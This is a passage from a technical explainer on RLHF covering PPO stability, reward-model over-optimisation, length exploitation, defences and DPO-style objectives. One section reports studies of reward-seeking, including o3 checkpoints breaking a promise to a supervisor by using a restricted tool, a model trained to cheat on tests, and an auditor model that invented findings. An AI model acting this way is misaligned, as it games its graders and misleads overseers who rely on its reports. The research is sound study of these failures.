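Zheng and colleagues describe a failure that was not visible in the main training curves. In a run with a basic version of PPO, the loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but both people and GPT-4 judged that the responses had not improved accordingly. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated. They call this pattern collapse. Better optimisation can delay it but can't correct the reward model's scores.

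Other measurements did show the problem. Responses grew longer, and the KL divergence from the supervised model rose. Perplexity fell, meaning the policy assigned higher probability to its own text. The distribution of rewards also developed a long tail of unusually high scores.

The researchers then compared ways of keeping the policy from moving too far. Many changes helped for a while, but only penalties based on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05. Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen little effect, though its reward scale may have differed. Changing PPO's clipping range made little difference. Limiting the overall size of gradients had no visible effect, but the researchers kept the limit.

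Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines these steps:

- Start the policy from a supervised model. Starting from a pretrained model without this stage failed.
- Start the critic from the reward model and train it before the policy.
- Normalise rewards using past scores, clip extreme values, and subtract a KL penalty.
- Keep only a small store of past responses, and limit the size of gradients and of changes in the critic's predictions.
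- Add ordinary pretraining text to the objective, as InstructGPT did.

PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that invited harmful answers, people preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, with the rest tied. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%.

Direct comparisons support the recipe's KL penalty and critic training, but its gradient limits are mostly convention. Most comparisons used one 7-billion-parameter model and a subset of the Chinese data. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on stability, which doesn't guarantee better answers.

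### Small details and model size

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate for all of them. They list over 20 implementation details, but they copied or inferred most of these from OpenAI's code and did not test each one separately.

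Dropout can make PPO training unstable because it makes the network's output random. PPO's probability ratios then differ from 1 even before the first update, so clipping acts on random differences. The randomness also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

Low numerical precision can also distort PPO's probability ratio. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625, so two log-probabilities near −10 can each be off by 0.03, which changes the ratio by up to 6%. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) reports ratios above a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Rounding the final log-probabilities can't produce such a ratio for a single token, so other errors probably contributed. To fix the problem, Haque, Islam and Karray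 used 32-bit numbers throughout PPO, skipped minibatches with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights after an invalid update.

They also found a bug that made runs look stable because the training software had frozen the adapter weights that PPO was supposed to change, so the policy learned nothing. In their ablation on a 70-million-parameter model, one version had this bug, another crashed on the first minibatch, and only the version with all the fixes trained to the end. The model's reward did not improve even in that version, and the ablation does not show which fixes were necessary for training to finish.

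In Huang and colleagues' experiments, results improved with model size. GPT-3.5 chose summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released. PPO did better than supervised training at every summary length.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs achieved a higher total reward, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces. Their KL divergences from the supervised model were about 50 and 85 nats.

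Policy size may not be the main reason. Each policy was trained against a reward model of the same size, and the smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger two. The experiment doesn't show whether a small policy would do well with a better reward model.

### What to monitor

| Signal | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
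| KL from the reference model | Keeps rising while judged quality stalls | Weak KL penalty, reward exploitation |
| Entropy | Falls towards zero or rises without settling | Too many updates, high learning rate |
| Response length | Approaches the limit or suddenly shrinks | Missing end-of-text tokens, length bias in the reward |
| Fraction of clipped tokens | Above zero on the first update, or high on later ones | Incorrect log-probabilities, too many updates |
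| Critic's explained variance | Stays below zero or swings sharply | Untrained critic, noisy rewards |

The fraction of clipped tokens is the share of tokens whose probability ratio is outside PPO's clipping range. If the current policy sampled the batch, this fraction should be zero on the first update. If it isn't, the code is computing different probabilities for the same policy, for example because of dropout or a mismatch between the sampling and training software. With one update per batch, the fraction is useful only for catching such errors.

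Explained variance can also mislead. Adding 3 to every prediction leaves it unchanged, even though this shifts every error by 3 points. It can also be high when training has failed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' baseline runs, it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

No single value of KL divergence is safe in every case, because the divergence adds up over tokens and longer responses can accumulate more of it. Zheng and colleagues saw large improvements in quality with almost no divergence from the supervised model. A change in the trend is therefore more informative than the value itself, especially alongside sample responses.

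Saved checkpoints let developers return to an earlier version of the model, but they still have to choose which one. *Probing Preference Representations* saves a checkpoint every 200 steps and keeps the one with the highest reward score. This method can't detect pattern collapse, because the reward score keeps rising as it happens. Kutalev and Markoff instead tracked scores on standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding during training, and watched for any that started to fall.

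## What happens when the model exploits its reward model?

Training can run smoothly and still make the answers worse, as in the pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed. The general problem is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people care about levels off or falls. Remedies for instability don't help, because the optimiser is successfully maximising a flawed score. A better critic, for example, only predicts that score more accurately.

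### Why the errors get worse under optimisation

Developers usually check a reward model on ordinary answers. PPO then raises the probability of the answers that score highest, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. For an answer that scores s points above average,

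expected gain in quality = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and the noise in the reward model's score are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 0.5, an answer that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This noise makes the gains smaller than the scores suggest, but expected quality still rises with the score.

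Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the reward model's training data. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons. The reward model may then learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy can write answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

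### Measuring the decline

To measure over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model with a range of KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. One heavily optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

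Every point on such a curve requires many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. For optimisation they used either PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

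These are some of the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers sampled | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy preferred a tornado to the right answer. Gold scores for a single question jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's average score set to zero, the fitted gold scores are

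RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. This β is again unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is α − β − β log d for RL and α − 2βd for best-of-n. The last three rows of the table use invented coefficients to show the shapes, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for RL, and α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

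| | RL | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | e^(α/β − 1) | α / 2β |
| Gold score at the peak | β e^(α/β − 1) | α² / 4β |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | e^(α/β) | α / β |
| Example: KL at the peak | 20 nats | 4 nats |
| Example: gold score at the peak | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Example: KL when the gain is gone | 148 nats | 16 nats |

The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is a stricter test than fitting existing data.

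Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For RL, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent, even a modest fall has a large effect. In the example above, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training for one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

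Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. It started with a higher score and gained less. The researchers tested only those two sizes.

With RL, the answers improved and then got worse at far higher KL divergences than with best-of-n. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, where RL reached a higher peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore doesn't show what is safe for the other.

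More recent work asks how much data a given KL budget requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K is the larger of the two, more optimisation brings no further gain. Extra data then helps very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which improves performance by about 41%. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the exact budget at which the gains stop.

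All these curves measure disagreement between two reward models. The gold model may share errors with its proxies and may also differ from what people want, so actual quality could start to decline earlier than the curves show. Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods such as DPO.

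### Longer answers

Writing longer answers is the best-documented way for a model to exploit its reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined reward models trained on three public preference datasets and found that scores correlated strongly with answer length. To see how much of PPO's reward gain came from length, they compared answers of similar length before and after training.

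An invented example shows why the comparison is necessary. Suppose that short answers initially score 0 and long ones 1, and that 20% of answers are long, so the average is 0.2. After PPO, short answers score 0.1, long ones score 1.1, and 80% are long. The average has risen by 0.7 to 0.9, but answers of a given length have improved by only 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from the larger share of long answers. Singhal and colleagues found that much of the reward gain in real PPO runs also came from a shift toward longer answers.

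When Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length, it reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model that PPO with a learned reward had achieved. The judge was another language model, which may favour long answers, and some questions do deserve longer ones. Still, a higher win rate after PPO is weak evidence of better content unless the comparison controls for length. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, part of their gain remained. Singhal and colleagues also tried several changes to the reward model and to PPO to stop the growth in length. These reduced it, but none worked well on every dataset.

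### Defences

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty strengths and found that policies at the same KL divergence from the starting point had the same gold score, whatever the penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Its effect on quality was like that of stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. A penalty is still convenient because it can hold a policy near a chosen divergence without the need to time the end of the run. But KL divergence is a crude measure of harm, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and a large change can be unrelated to the reward.

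**Early stopping** is hard to time because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks. The fitted curves would locate the peak, but fitting them requires gold scores, which outside a synthetic experiment means human judgements. Developers can have people judge samples at intervals, or use a second model as a judge and accept its biases.

**Ensembles.** Reward models trained with different random seeds often disagree about unusual answers. For example, three models might score one answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The second answer has the higher average (1.2 against 1.0), but using the lowest score as the reward favours the first. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this rule, and a similar one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Both rules nearly eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-n.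 With PPO they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake, such as overrating long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found shared errors in *Helping or Herding?*, even among reward models that had been pretrained separately.

**Fresh preference data.** Developers can keep retraining the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers, as Anthropic did. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, the total is

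k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

so retraining adds βd log k. At the peak of the RL example, four stages would raise the gold score from 0.90 to 2.14. Nobody measured this gain. The calculation assumes that the distances simply add up, and it can't hold for very large k, where it predicts unlimited improvement. Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment is direct evidence, though, that stale comparisons do harm.

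In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to exploit, but they also had to include targets without hidden bad behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

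### Do models learn to please the grader?

Gao and colleagues expected their scaling laws to miss cases where a more capable policy might work out how its answers are graded and aim for the grade, because their own models were too weak to do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking when it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. Ordinary training can't reveal this tendency while the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then behave the same way.

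The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the preferences. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate when the grader rewards loops)

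If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. The researchers put these claims into the training data because a capable model may not believe them in a prompt or may recognise the prompt as a test.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

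| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before training on any of the documents. The large gap therefore comes mostly from the other condition, where the checkpoint became honest because the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

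Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on its tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

The o3 result may not generalise. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The o3 result also comes from capabilities training, so it does not directly measure PPO against a reward model learned from human preferences.

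Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as laboratories scale up reinforcement learning, and they suspect that it will be hard to train away. *Physics of RL* offers a possible mechanism in a toy mathematical model. Reasoning about the grader can be reinforced in every training environment, while a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only by samples from that environment. In the toy model, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking becomes dominant even when it starts out very rare.

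Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified it across several training set-ups and models.

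## How does DPO learn from preferences without a reward model, and why was it taken up?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under certain assumptions, the policy that minimises DPO's loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective used in PPO.

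### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt x, the objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

averaged over the policy's own responses. Since r = β log e^(r/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

−β E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the expression under the policy were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to one. Dividing by the sum fixes that:

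Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective becomes

−β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

Nobody can compute π* from this formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. PPO avoids the sum by sampling. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

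r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward is β times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first section's example had two equally likely responses with rewards one point apart. If those rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1, then Z is 1.859 and π* gives the responses probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each gives back the rewards.

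The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. With h(y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the log-ratio of the policy in training, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β h(y_w) − β h(y_l) )

This is the reward model's loss from the start of the pipeline, with βh in place of the score. In code it takes three lines:

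```
h_chosen   = policy_logp(chosen)   - reference_logp(chosen)
h_rejected = policy_logp(rejected) - reference_logp(rejected)
loss       = -log(sigmoid(beta * (h_chosen - h_rejected)))
```

The text in the pair is fixed, so nothing blocks backpropagation. The gradient runs from the loss straight into the policy's log-probabilities.

### One pair, worked through

Take β = 0.1, a log-ratio of +1 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen response about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about a seventh. The margin is

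0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.3

The policy therefore predicts the human choice with probability σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554.

The gradient of the loss is

−β σ( β h(y_l) − β h(y_w) ) [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it, σ(−0.3) = 0.426, is the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong outcome. It sets how much the pair counts:

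| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (wrong order) | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO weights each pair of responses so that a pair the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect. This weight matters a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried maximising the log-probability of the chosen response and minimising that of the rejected one, without the weight. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the policy could keep reducing this loss by making the rejected response less likely. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote "when" dozens of times in a row.

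β controls how far the policy has to move. To predict a human choice with 90% confidence, the margin must be 2.2. At β = 0.1 that takes a gap of 22 between the two log-ratios, and at β = 0.5 a gap of 4.4. A smaller β thus allows more drift from the reference model, as it does in PPO. Only the gap counts, however. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +1 and −2, so the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely.

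### The reward that remains

DPO is "reward-free" only in that it trains no separate reward model. It still has an implicit reward, βh, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Anyone with the policy and the reference model can compute this reward for any response and use it to rank responses.

DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, even though it writes the reward as β log(π / π_ref). Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each family of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that can be written this way.

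"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also uses the derivation to explain some of PPO's instability. The term β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, acts as a baseline. PPO has to estimate this baseline, usually with a critic. DPO doesn't need one because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

The derivation treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it with each token as an action. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so each token has its own share of the implicit reward. For the optimal policy, that share equals

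r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where V is the value under the optimal policy. PPO's one-step error δ has the same form when there is no discount. DPO can therefore assign some credit to individual tokens, although its labels cover only whole responses.

### What the proof assumes

DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a single score for each response explains every comparison. β must be positive, and the reference model must give every response some probability, or the log-ratio is undefined. Softmax outputs meet this last condition in principle.

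The result also concerns the best possible policy, π*. It assumes that the network can represent π* and that there are enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response. Real datasets often compare only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. DPO and PPO can then learn different policies from the same comparisons, and the proof doesn't establish which will be better.

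The source of the pairs matters for the same reason. In the original method, the reference model generates both responses and people compare them. Developers usually prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the one that generated the responses.

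### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference pairs and the final score. They plotted the score against the KL divergence from the reference model for 22 training runs, which covered several methods and settings. DPO reached the highest score at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward. That version scored lower because it maximised the reward less efficiently, at least with the settings they tried, and not because its reward model was inaccurate.

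The summarisation experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's held up much better. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

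A direct comparison of the two methods on Reddit posts was closer, and depended on the judge:

| Judge | Preferred DPO to PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points | 47% |
| GPT-4, also told that a good summary is concise | 54% |
| People | 58% |

GPT-4 rated longer, more repetitive summaries higher than people did unless the prompt mentioned conciseness, so the main results use the prompt that mentioned it. People agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons.

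The dialogue experiment had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues. They also tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. DPO was also the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to those marked as preferred in the dataset.

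The experiments are good evidence that DPO works with little tuning. The researchers barely adjusted β, using 0.1 in most experiments and 0.5 for summarisation. The experiments are weaker evidence that DPO is better than well-tuned PPO, because the largest model had 6 billion parameters and PPO's results depend heavily on implementation details.

### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Many variants followed, and most change one part of the loss. In the table, h is again the log-ratio to the reference model, and ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token under the policy alone. The subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected responses.

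| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β(h_w − h_l) ) |
| IPO | ( h_w − h_l − 1/(2β) )² |
| KTO, good response | 1 − σ( β(h − z) ) |
| KTO, bad response | 1 − σ( β(z − h) ) |
| SimPO | −log σ( β(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) − γ ) |
| ORPO | −ℓ_w − λ log σ( log odds_w − log odds_l ) |

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) deals with preferences that look certain. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can explain this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Even if only 80% of people would prefer a response, a dataset with one vote on the pair records a certain win. A separately trained reward model usually underfits such data, which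 accidentally protects the policy, but DPO lacks that protection. IPO trains the policy towards a fixed gap between the log-ratios. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training would widen the gap of 3 in the worked example and narrow a gap of 8.

**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, not a comparison between two responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues observe in *KTO* (2024) that companies can collect such labels more cheaply than comparisons. The loss is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the reference point is z, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A crude overall change to the policy that makes good responses more probable also raises z, so it does not improve the loss.

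The loss flattens at both ends, so a response that the policy finds extremely unlikely has little effect even if it is labeled "good". This limits the harm from mistaken labels, but it also limits what the policy learns from correctly labeled examples that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and still matched or beat DPO.

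**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue that DPO's reward doesn't match how text is generated, because the reward compares the policy with the reference model, while generation uses only the policy's own probabilities. After DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses this average as the reward and trains the policy so that the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by at least γ. When the log-probability was not divided by length, the policy drifted towards long, poor responses. SimPO has no KL term to keep the policy close to the starting model, so it relies on a low learning rate and varied data instead.

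**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) also has no reference model, and it merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning, so one training stage can replace two. The first term of its loss is the usual imitation loss on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, p / (1 − p), where p is the typical probability of a token in the response. *ORPO* (2024) reports that the method's advantage over DPO, as judged by a reward model, grew with model size.

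Each new method tends to win in the paper that introduces it. Meng and colleagues trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with all five losses. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

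DPO beats KTO in this comparison. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained another Mistral-based model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DPO scored 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%. The tests measure different abilities. The best learning rate for KTO is also usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, so the choice of settings can easily determine which method scores higher. Lambert concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

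### Why developers switched

When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that most openly released models described as "aligned" had received only supervised fine-tuning.

DPO removed several obstacles, including PPO's high memory use. It keeps two models in memory where PPO usually needs four, and trains only one of them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that halves the memory for weights to 28 GB and for the Adam optimiser's averages to 56 GB. The reference model's log-probabilities for a fixed dataset never change, so developers can also compute them once, store them and unload the model. This halves the memory for weights again, but with Adam's averages included the total falls only from 84 GB to 70 GB, before gradients and activations. Lambert's statement that it halves peak memory is therefore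 true only of the weights.

DPO also does no sampling during training, the step that takes up most of PPO's time. It processes each finished response in a single pass, as supervised training does. Someone still has to generate the responses and judge them, but many teams can then share the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that DPO and its relatives were developed because RLHF was often slow, mainly due to sampling, and quite unstable, especially when training ran across many machines.

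Finally, DPO has fewer settings than PPO. It has no critic to warm up, and no clipping range, λ or reward normalisation to tune. Its loss fits into ordinary fine-tuning software, so a team that could already do supervised training needed little new code.

Although DPO was simple, developers didn't find data and settings that worked well until about the autumn of 2023. The learning rates that worked were surprisingly low, around 0.0000005. The data often came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by a strong language model rather than a person.

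Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first popular model to use this combination. It was made by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on example dialogues and then training it with DPO on UltraFeedback. Tülu 2 scaled DPO to 70 billion parameters the following month. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, written in December 2023 by a member of the Tülu 2 team, rates the 70-billion-parameter model as about equal to the original ChatGPT on average. Lambert also lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant.

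The team member is cautious about why DPO succeeded. He or she credits the data and the search for good settings, and says that people loved DPO because it was straightforward to implement. PPO was so tricky to work with that its limits remained unknown. It seemed partly chance that the models that broke through had used DPO. This is more plausible because SLiC-HF, which also trained directly on preferences, came out before DPO but never caught on, for reasons that Lambert finds hard to untangle.

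Developers with a working reinforcement learning system had less reason to switch to DPO. Meta used reinforcement learning for Llama 2 in 2023. In its report on the model, Meta acknowledged that reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability but said that the method "proved highly effective", particularly given its cost and time effectiveness (quoted in Lambert, 2024, *Life after DPO*). Meta nevertheless switched to DPO within about a year, for Llama 3 Instruct.

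Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023, was trained with online reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Its developers tried DPO first and saw no significant improvement over their starting model, OpenChat 3.5. Online reinforcement learning needed careful tuning but gave strong results. As Interconnects quotes them, they suspected that DPO had little to add because OpenChat had already gone through another form of offline preference training. They expected future pipelines to use a method such as DPO to build a strong starting model, then online reinforcement learning to improve it.

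## Do reward-free objectives match PPO?

When PPO and DPO learn from the same fixed set of comparisons, PPO usually does slightly better on general benchmarks and much better on some programming tasks. DPO improves when it trains on fresh responses from its own policy, and then comes close to PPO on dialogue. But this requires a reward model or another judge, as well as generating text during training, so DPO loses much of its simplicity.

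### A counterexample with three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO can reach bad policies that PPO can't. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy DPO may reach | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
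| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, DPO's loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is lowest whenever b = 0, so y₃ can take any share of the remaining probability. PPO can't give y₃ any probability, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never generates.

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model and maximising its score also minimises DPO's loss. DPO can therefore end up with any policy that exploits a flawed reward model, even though DPO doesn't train a reward model. They then use the counterexample to show that DPO also has solutions that PPO does not, so PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's.

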